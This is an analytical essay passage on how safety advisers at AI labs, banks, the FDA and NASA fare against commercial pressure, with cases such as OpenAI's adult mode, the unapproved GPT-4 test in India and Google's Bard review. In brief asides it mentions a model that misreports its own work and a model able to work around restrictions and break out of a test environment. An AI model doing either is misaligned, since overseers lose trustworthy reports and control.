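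Delay is less useful against some other dangers. A few weeks is too short to protect people against a new disease, because vaccines and stockpiles can take years to prepare. A company that delays a model because it could help make biological weapons may therefore have to rely mainly on better filters. Delaying a model that misreports its own work helps customers only if the developer uses the time to find the cause.

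The nine weeks between Project Glasswing and Fable 5 gave partners time to look for flaws and Anthropic time to work on safeguards. But Anthropic does not appear to have specified in April how good the safeguards had to be before it would open access. An adviser who proposes a restriction should also ask for such a standard and for a named person to judge whether the company has met it. Otherwise executives can lift the restriction just to stop losing sales.

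## When advice met commercial pressure

Lost sales can lead a company to gradually loosen a restriction even when nobody there disputes the danger. The pressure is greater when executives want a launch that their advisers oppose. Several such disputes became public between 2023 and 2026, through leaks to reporters or evidence in court. The best documented concerns OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica.

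### OpenAI's adult mode

In early 2021, OpenAI executives noticed that much of the traffic from one customer, the text adventure game AI Dungeon, was sexual. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the game sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes they had not asked for. OpenAI removed AI Dungeon from its platform, and late that year, before the release of ChatGPT, its safety staff wrote a rule against erotic content. In 2024 some employees and executives proposed a range of porn-related products. Colleagues replied that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposals did not advance.

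In October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", could safely relax most restrictions, and would allow "erotica for verified adults", as quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. The company planned to launch the feature in December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman gave employees no advance notice of the post. He published it hours after OpenAI had introduced its council on well-being and AI, a group of eight experts in fields such as psychology and cognitive neuroscience.

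An announcement like this makes an adviser's job harder, because a chief executive who has promised a product loses some trust if it never appears, just as a company does when it breaks a published safety rule. From October on, anyone who opposed adult mode was asking Altman to reverse himself publicly.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go ahead. Altman had suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue, and the company's losses were mounting. In December it declared a "code red" over the success of Google's Gemini chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed 'adult mode' fired for sexual discrimination*, another *Journal* report, adds that xAI had found that looser limits on sexual content increased use of its chatbot, Grok. Some staff supported the change on principle because they worried that a ban on erotic chats relied on the same reasoning once used to ban LGBT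 content.

The council met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026. Its members had already expressed strong reservations about allowing sexual chats in ChatGPT, and the company told them it was going ahead anyway. The members were furious and unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways into the sexual chats. One member, citing users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

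Staff had reached similar conclusions. In internal documents they listed the risks of compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift toward more extreme content and the loss of offline relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, told colleagues that she opposed the feature. She thought OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content, and that its protections against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI fired her in early January, telling her she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

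### The age checks

OpenAI planned to keep minors away from erotica with a system that estimates whether a user is over 18 from how they use ChatGPT. At one point it classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to people who spoke to the *Journal*. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million would pass as adults. Many of them would never look for erotica. Even with an error rate of 1%, about a million minors would still pass as adults.

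The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general. The 12% figure is more useful because it covers only the error that exposes children, mistaking minors for adults. OpenAI could reduce that error by treating users of uncertain age as minors, but it would then turn away more adults or have to ask them for proof of age.

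A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. That may well be true, but the company's proposal would have added a new risk to every error, so an industry-standard error rate could still be too high for this use. Even a perfect age check would not have addressed the council's other warning, about dependence, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too. OpenAI's answer was to train its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need relationships in the real world. It also planned to monitor the long-term effects, but monitoring could measure dependence only after some users had developed it.

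### From delay to shelving

OpenAI missed its December date and set a new one for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. The company still planned to release the feature, but only for text.

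On March 25, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. A spokesperson described the model as "on hold", according to Business Today (2026), which also mentions an internal debate over whether to scrap it. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

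By then OpenAI had several reasons to stop. Its engineers had spent years training models to avoid sexual content, and found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers trained models on data that included such content, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees asked what the project had to do with the company's mission to benefit humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

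The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The order of events gives this some support, since OpenAI did not change the plan when the council unanimously opposed it in January, but shelved it after investors objected too. But other things changed in the same weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI was moving its effort to productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, the same week it shelved the plan. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among the top risks to its business. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, adds that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the effects of chatbots on children.

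The earlier worked example helps explain why the investors may have succeeded where the council failed. In that example, a company that bore a fifth of the loss went ahead with a release after an alarm because its benefit of 50 was larger than its expected loss of about 28. The council could argue only that the danger was greater than OpenAI thought. The investors argued that the benefit was small, and in the example a benefit below about 28 would stop the release without any new evidence of danger. Lawsuits raise the company's expected loss by making it bear more of the harm.

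The council may still have influenced the result indirectly, through press coverage. The *Journal* had reported the council's opposition in February and again in March, and an investor worried about OpenAI's reputation had more reason to worry after reading that the company's own experts feared a "suicide coach". OpenAI has not said which objection mattered most.

### GPT-4 in India

The council on well-being could only advise, but some earlier disputes at OpenAI involved the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review and approve frontier models before their release. OpenAI had set up the board jointly with Microsoft, its largest backer at the time. Microsoft described the board in an October 2023 statement, summarised in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

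Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. The *New Yorker* described the test in an April 2026 investigation of Altman. Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft's commercial motive was probably to improve Bing, since it was preparing to add a chatbot to the search engine.

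OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test through any formal channel. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps the advice came from staff who did not tell their superiors, or perhaps the leadership knew of the proposal but not that Microsoft had acted on it. This matters for judging Altman, because he could not have told the board about the test if he did not know it had happened.

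Microsoft changed its account of its chatbot tests in India. In 2023, when users were complaining about the Bing chatbot's behaviour, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4. After the *New Yorker* published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that they had. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* treats this as confirmation of a story that had circulated for some time. The test's lack of approval from the safety board is therefore among the better-supported facts in these disputes, but it is much less certain who at OpenAI knew, and when.

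Requiring the board's approval did not stop the release, because Microsoft had the model and could give users access without waiting. OpenAI's own advisers could have done everything right and still failed to prevent it. An approval requirement can prevent a release only if the release is technically impossible without approval, or if skipping approval brings a penalty that the other party would notice. The accounts of the Indian test do not mention any penalty.

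### Murati's account of a missing review

The safety board came up again in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival xAI, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. His lawyers used the safety board as evidence of how Altman ran the company.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Asked whether she understood Altman to have been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

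The dispute was about whether anyone would assess the model's safety. Murati, who was a senior executive and not a safety adviser, did not describe a test that had found the model dangerous. If her account is right, the claim she heard relied on the authority of lawyers, who can say whether a rule applies but not whether a model is safe. She could check the claim only because it named a department she could ask. A vaguer claim, for example that the model was only a small update, would have been harder to check.

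Her motives are mixed, but they don't make her account easy to dismiss. She now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors who removed him to justify their decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In a *Verge* report reposted by techyes, she describes her criticism as "completely management related", whereas a witness who wanted to damage OpenAI could have made more of the safety question.

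McCauley also testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them. According to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms, she said that he was dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and had wrongly claimed that lawyers exempted it from safety review "before its launch in India". The report probably merges two separate disputes. In the other accounts, Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India, and Altman told Murati about a legal exemption for a new model.

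The board had also caught a discrepancy earlier. In late 2022, according to the *New Yorker* investigation, Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* repeats this account and treats it as an allegation. The approval requirement may not have stopped anything, but it was useful because approval was a yes-or-no fact that a director could check by requesting the documents.

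ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shows how little information the directors sometimes had. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. She described the board's exclusion from the launch but did not describe a warning that OpenAI ignored.

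### What the jury decided

Murati and McCauley testified under oath, which makes their accounts more reliable than an anonymous quotation, but no court has found that those accounts are true. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit because he had brought the claims too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore does not establish whether Altman misled Murati.

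The trial was not designed to answer that question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman testified that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports. This general defence does not address what he said to Murati.

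The Californian news site Piedmont Exedra describes the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about governance based on what Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that Altman skipped the review.

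Schizer's reasoning is still useful to anyone who depends on a review process. If a model causes no harm after an unapproved release, the review can look unnecessary, and the next executive who wants to save time can cite that outcome. Schizer's standard is to judge the decision by what the executive knew and said at the time.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o's first release, in May 2024, into a single week. In reporting carried by the Sun Journal, a company representative said he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that it had already tested. The preparedness team, which ran the tests, spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and hired human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands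 of dollars, so that it could start as soon as it had the model.

The plan was a sensible way to let test results affect the release when executives would not move the date. An adviser who found a problem would only have to ask for a different version of the model, which is much easier to grant than a cancelled launch. This works only if an older version is good enough to sell and the tests can find the problem within a week. As the representative described it, the plan also did not define "alarming".

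OpenAI launched the newer version on schedule. Either the tests found no serious problems or a week was too short to find them, and the launch alone is not enough to tell which.

### Google's Bard

In early 2023 Google was under pressure from ChatGPT and wanted its own chatbot on the market. In March two employees who reviewed its AI products recommended against releasing Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the *New York Times* reported the following month. According to the newspaper's sources, the director of their group edited their assessment to remove the recommendation and play down the risks before it went further. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the assessment.

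The director disputed this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, added to the list of risks, and then passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, with a warning that it could give wrong answers.

The two accounts agree that the document changed after it left the reviewers and before it reached the people who decided. A manager may have good reasons to edit a report, and one who adds risks while removing the conclusion is not necessarily hiding anything. But executives expect a list of risks with every new product, and when a report only lists risks, they can approve the product without contradicting anyone. If they launch despite a recommendation not to, they overrule their reviewers and may later have to explain why.

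The reviewers' original recommendation did not reach Google's senior leaders, much as the *Challenger* warning stopped with a NASA manager who decided not to pass it on. The leaders might have overruled the reviewers anyway, since Google had a strong reason to release something and the disclaimers offered an easy compromise. But if they had seen the recommendation, they would at least have had to make the choice themselves.

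### Meta's chatbot companions

Meta built companion chatbots that could engage in romantic role play. Internal messages about the chatbots became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general filed them in a child-safety lawsuit against the company. According to Reuters' account of the filing, some of Meta's safety staff had objected in early 2024 to companions designed for romantic or sexual interaction and warned about the risk to minors. The state alleged that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to the companions and rejected tighter controls that the staff wanted.

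Meta replied that the state's selection of documents was misleading, and that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The filing quoted employees describing his views but included no messages he wrote himself. It is therefore good evidence that staff objected, but weaker evidence of what he knew or why he decided as he did. Meta's commercial interest is easier to infer, since a chatbot companion that people return to every day gives them a reason to stay on its services.

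By March 2026 Meta had told the *Journal* that romantic role play was unavailable to accounts registered to minors, and that it was building parental controls. A child who registers with a false age can get around the role-play restriction. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tests products for child safety, found in late 2025 and early 2026 that Meta AI and Grok sometimes sent sexualised content to teenagers.

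OpenAI and Meta faced similar objections from their advisers. OpenAI shelved its feature before release, while Meta had to restrict one that people were already using, after regulators and courts had taken up the harm. Advisers probably have their best chance of influencing the decision before launch, when stopping would cost the company only projected revenue and nobody is yet in the habit of using the product.

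### What helped the advisers

The table compares four things that might have strengthened an adviser's position. "None reported" means only that the public accounts do not mention any.

| Dispute | Allies | Measured risk | Legal exposure | Required approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult mode, January 2026 | Some staff | Possibly the 12% error rate | Lawsuits over users' deaths | None reported | Continue |
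| Adult mode, March 2026 | Staff and investors | The 12% error rate | Lawsuits listed as a top business risk | None reported | Shelve |
| GPT-4 in India | OpenAI itself, reportedly | None reported | None reported | Joint safety board | Test without approval |
| Murati's model | None reported | None reported | None reported | Joint safety board | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Some staff | Scorecard of test results | None reported | Leadership, advised by the safety group | Launch on schedule |
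| Bard | None reported above the reviewers | Examples of bad answers | None reported | Senior leaders | Limited launch |
| Meta's companions | Several safety staff | None reported | The state sued later | None reported | Launch |

Allies seem to have mattered most, and their position mattered more than their number. Eight experts objected to adult mode, but OpenAI shelved it only after some of its financial backers objected too. In 2024, however, employees defeated earlier proposals for porn-related products by arguing with colleagues, before Altman had promised anything in public. A small group may be enough to stop an idea while it is still a proposal, but stopping it after the chief executive has announced it may take a much more powerful one.

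The 12% error rate is the only published figure that directly measures one of these dangers, and the feature it concerned is the only one in the table that the company dropped. This is weaker evidence that hard numbers influence decisions than it appears, because the *Journal* does not report when OpenAI measured the rate, and the executives may not have known it when they dismissed the council's advice in January. A number can also narrow the discussion. If staff report that the age check fails 12% of the time, the launch owner can offer to cut that to 5% and treat the matter as closed, leaving out emotional dependence, which nobody has measured.

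Legal exposure probably helped to end adult mode. The lawsuits concerned emotional attachment and suicide, the same dangers the council had described, so OpenAI could see what it risked by making a mistake. But legal pressure comes late. Families could sue only after people had died, and New Mexico obtained Meta's messages about two years after staff wrote them. An adviser warning about a new kind of harm has no lawsuits to cite. Legal advice can also be used to justify less scrutiny. In Murati's account, the reason given for skipping a review was a supposed opinion from the lawyers.

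Requiring a signature did little to stop anyone in these cases. Microsoft went ahead without one, and Murati's evidence suggests that an executive could try to argue that the requirement did not apply. The requirement mainly made a breach easy to recognise. Toner could ask for the approvals, McCauley could see that Microsoft had gone ahead in India without one, and Murati could ask Kwon whether an exemption existed. Nobody had to prove that GPT-4 was dangerous to show that Microsoft had skipped the review. The Bard reviewers and OpenAI's council could not ask a comparable question, because no rule required either company to get their agreement.

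### Disputes that stay private

These cases are a poor sample of what happens when advisers object, because advisers who are overruled may be angry or frightened enough to call a journalist, while those who succeed have little reason to. Suppose that advisers at several companies raise 100 serious objections to launches, and executives accept 60 and overrule 40. If the public hears of one in 20 of the accepted objections and one in four of the overruled ones, it will know of three that were accepted and ten that were overruled. It will then conclude that executives overrule 77% of objections, when the true figure is 40%.

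The numbers are invented, but the adult mode reporting contains real examples of successes that nearly stayed hidden. Employees stopped the 2024 proposals without publicity, and the safety staff's 2021 ban came from a little-known internal debate. Readers learned of both only because reporters researched the background to a later fight, and both would probably have stayed unknown if OpenAI had never revived the idea.

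Many defeats also stay hidden. An adviser who is overruled may stay quiet after deciding that the executives had a reasonable case, or in the hope of having more influence next time. Others fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, citing a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whether or not the firings were justified, the researchers' colleagues will have noticed them. Some objections never become disputes because advisers who expect to lose do not write them down.

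If as many defeats as successes stayed hidden, the overall rate would be accurate, but the comparison in the table could still mislead. A dispute with many participants has more people who might talk to a reporter, so a lone reviewer's defeat is less likely to appear in the record than a whole council's. This may make allies look less useful than they are. Written warnings also survive better than spoken ones, and a court can order a company to hand them over, so advisers who put their warnings in writing are over-represented among known defeats.

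Lawsuits also bias the evidence toward cases where advisers were right. New Mexico's attorney general looked for messages that would support a case about harm to children, and Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who would help Musk. Nobody sues over a product that proved harmless despite a warning, so lawsuits don't reveal when executives correctly overruled an adviser. Advisers' mistakes also stay hidden when a company cancels a safe product on their advice, because neither the company nor its customers find out what they missed.

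## What gives advisers power, and what they can do when overruled

Advisers' influence is more fully documented at US banks and the US drug regulator than at AI companies, where the evidence comes from leaks and lawsuits. Listed banks describe their management in annual filings whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the regulator publishes its advisers' votes even when it follows them.

### Risk officers in American banks

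A bank's chief risk officer, like an AI company's safety team, measures risks that others in the company make money by taking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks that gave this officer more standing had less risk of extreme losses. They studied 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and scored each group for every year with available data from 1994 to 2009.

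Four of the six items in the score concern the officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive, whether they are among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

The study measured a bank's risk as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. The average across the sample was 4.7%. Banks with a higher score one year had smaller falls the next. A score one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between banks, went with falls that were 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on how the study adjusted for other differences. At that rate, a fall of 4.7% would shrink to between about 4.4% and 4.1%.

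That effect is modest, but it also appeared during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. The reason is less clear. These banks seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

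A cautious bank may also choose both a strong risk officer and a safe business, in which case the officer gets credit for the bank's existing caution. Further tests by Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that this is not the whole explanation, though they admit that the officer's effect is very hard to separate from the bank's caution. They also found that the banks with the largest extreme losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did afterwards. This is discouraging for anyone who expects AI safety teams to gain authority after a serious scare.

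Having a risk officer seems to do little on its own. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, but the financial crisis still happened. The authors cite an earlier finding that mortgage lenders had fewer defaults when their risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Pay probably matters here as a sign of rank, so a lab could not get the same result by giving its head of safety a raise.

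The study measures losses to a bank's own shareholders. A risk officer who prevents those losses serves the owners' financial interests, whereas a safety adviser at an AI company may be asking the owners to give up profit to protect people outside the company. The safety adviser's job is harder, but the bank figures don't measure how much harder.

### Advisory votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a panel of outside experts to vote before it decides on a drug, but it does not have to follow the vote. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the 409 panel meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with a later decision.

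Part of that agreement arises because the FDA eventually approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in the comparison. Panels that always voted yes would have matched its decisions 78% of the time. The difference in approval rates between drugs the panels supported and drugs they opposed is more informative.

| New drugs | Panel voted for approval | Panel voted against |
|---|---|---|
| Approved within a year of the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
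| Approved by November 2022, leaving out votes that a later vote replaced | 142 of 147 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Median wait for the drugs that won approval | 74 days | 700 days |

A vote against a drug therefore often meant a long delay, and a third of those drugs eventually reached the market. New evidence may have justified many of these approvals. But the panels had voted to wait for clinical trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

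The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. It held 50 panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. After a panel voted against a drug, the FDA seldom reconvened it to review new evidence before approving the drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, attributes the reluctance to concern for the agency's reputation. Daval and colleagues report the pattern but do not establish a motive, and they note that meetings take a lot of time and effort.

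They also offer three explanations for the 88%. Panels may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise them to get the answer it wants. All three could apply to an AI company's advisers. The company would also have a stronger reason to overrule its advisers, because it would collect revenue from the model it deploys, while an FDA official collects none from the drug they approve. It could usually overrule them without the public learning how they had voted.

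### Two refusals at NASA

In 2003 foam from its fuel tank struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the damage later killed all seven astronauts. Three years later NASA wanted to launch *Discovery*, although foam could still come loose from parts of the tank called ice-frost ramps. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted to wait until engineers had redesigned the ramps. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, thought the ramps were less dangerous than their official rating implied, and he cleared the launch.

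Both men refused to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness. Spaceflight Now noted that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. But *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that each man added a handwritten note saying he did not oppose Griffin's decision to risk the shuttle, because the crew could shelter in the space station until a rescue if the shuttle was damaged.

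*Discovery* launched on July 4, 2006 and came home safely, though that does not prove Griffin right.

The two men apparently did not appear at NASA's press briefing after the review, as they are not among the speakers listed in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). But within days they issued a joint statement and answered reporters' questions. Before *Challenger*, a manager decided not to pass the engineers' warning upwards, whereas Griffin heard the objection from the people who held it and had to overrule them by name.

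Their objection did not stop the flight, and it was easier to overrule than most because NASA had somewhere to shelter the crew if foam badly damaged the shuttle. People outside an AI company have no such refuge if its model helps someone attack a hospital, and unlike the astronauts, they did not volunteer for the risk.

### Where an adviser's power comes from

The shuttle flew even though O'Connor and Scolese withheld their agreement, so asking for advisers' signatures is different from forbidding a launch without them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a binding signature, meaning a launch is forbidden without it, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Even a binding signature can't prevent a launch if someone else can release the product, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India. A company that does not want to give its advisers a general veto could make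 their signature binding for a few findings, such as a failed blocking evaluation, and advisory for the rest.

A direct line to the board lets an adviser raise a concern there after executives have rejected it. Two of the six items in the bank study describe the board's risk committee, but the study combines all six into one score, so we can't tell how much the committee contributed. The case for a direct line is still strong, because it allows an adviser to meet board members without executives in the room and put an item on the board's agenda.

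Protected tenure matters because an adviser who expects to lose the job over an objection may not raise it. None of the three industries offers a direct test of this. The closest is *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, which compares permanent panel members with those the FDA brings in for a single meeting. Temporary members who hope to be invited back might lean towards the answer the agency wants. Their recommendations matched the FDA's decision at 87.5% of the 88 meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

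FDA advisers also have careers elsewhere, so they lose little if the agency drops them. A safety researcher at an AI company could lose their salary, valuable shares and all access to the models. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the company's advisory group for one-year terms, so it can remove an awkward member by not reappointing them. A term of several years that only the board could cut short would make that harder. It would also protect bad advisers, which is a reason not to make the post permanent.

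Control over when testing ends may be the most underrated source of power. In the worked example, before any test has raised an alarm, the company that bears a fifth of the loss leaves out the filter that removes 80% of the risk, because releasing the model is worth 46 to it without the filter and 44.2 with it. If the safety team has the right to keep testing for another month, and the delay lowers the release's value to the company by 5, then waiting and releasing without the filter is worth only 41. The company will install the filter if the team offers to finish early once it is in place, because an immediate release with the filter is still worth 44.2.

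The team has gained this without a veto or any new evidence of danger. The filter costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 16, most of which would have fallen on other people. But the team could also use its right to extend testing to get a filter that costs more than the loss it prevents. If the chance of danger were 0.2% instead of 2%, the filter would prevent an expected loss of only 1.6, and the company would still install it to avoid the wait. This right therefore needs a time limit and someone to hear appeals.

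AI companies do not appear to give their advisers this right. OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its advisory group. The nearest equivalent to this right is the company's 30-minute alarm during training.

### Has OpenAI's safety committee stopped a release?

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a new arrangement in which company leadership briefs the committee on safety tests for major models, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until their concerns are addressed. Fortune (2024) described this as a move from making recommendations to having authority.

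The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the four-person panel dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to humanity's existence. That would include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health. But when OpenAI planned to allow erotica, the reported objections came from its staff and from a separate council with no power to delay anything.

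There is no public case of the committee ordering a delay. Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*, a weak source, reports that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI held models back in 2026 but presented those decisions as the company's own.

The committee's power to refuse a model can influence executives even if the committee never uses it, because executives who expect a refusal may postpone the model themselves. Executives may also not ask the committee because they expect it to approve everything. Outsiders would see no refusals in either case. OpenAI could show which explanation is right, without revealing any secrets, by publishing each year the number of releases for which the committee demanded more time or stronger safeguards.

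### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

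OpenAI denied the central claim, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which was based on the *Financial Times* report, and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publication. It also noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

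Despite the denial, both sides describe a different leader for each danger. They disagree about whether a team still exists under that arrangement, and the public does not know enough about budgets, staff numbers or meetings to judge.

The best argument for a central team is that somebody has to add up the risks. Ellul and Yerramilli open their paper with Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, describing banks whose senior managers knew about the subprime mortgages on their own books but not about their further exposure through partners, off-balance-sheet vehicles and complex securities. AI labs could have the same problem. A cyber team might accept a model's hacking skill, and another team might accept its tendency to work around restrictions, even though the two together would let it break out of a test environment. A central team also gives regulators and staff someone to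 hold responsible.

Specialists who sit with the engineers, however, see problems sooner and can get them fixed. TNW also makes this case, cautioning that warnings can go to a central team "to be filed rather than acted on". Something similar may have happened to the Model Behavior team's unease about GPT-4o, since it did not stop the launch.

Who sets an adviser's pay and promotion probably matters more than where the adviser sits. A biologist can work beside the engineers and still report to the head of safety. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its specialists have that protection and Jain can combine their findings, but they lack it if in practice they answer to the managers who ship the product. The slowdown of Astra in early August shows that OpenAI could still act on a danger after the reorganisation, but only days had passed, and people were still working from tests and habits from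 the old arrangement.

### Objecting inside the company

An overruled adviser can start with a written dissent, which is the least demanding option. The NASA notes are a good model because in them the two men separated the risk they would accept from the one they would not. The writer can also name the result that would change their mind, which gives executives an option besides refusing. But the dissent has to go through a channel where no manager can edit it, as Google's Bard reviewers found.

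Escalation to the board has once led to the removal of a lab's CEO. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman after Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, gave fellow directors a long memo accusing Altman of dishonesty. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

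The OpenAI board's 2023 fight with Sam Altman concerned his honesty rather than a particular release, so it is a poor guide to how a board would treat a request for another month of tests. But it shows that a board's legal power can fail when the staff and the main investor side with the chief executive. A director who remembers it may prefer to ask quietly for a delay, and an adviser should probably ask the board for a similarly small step.

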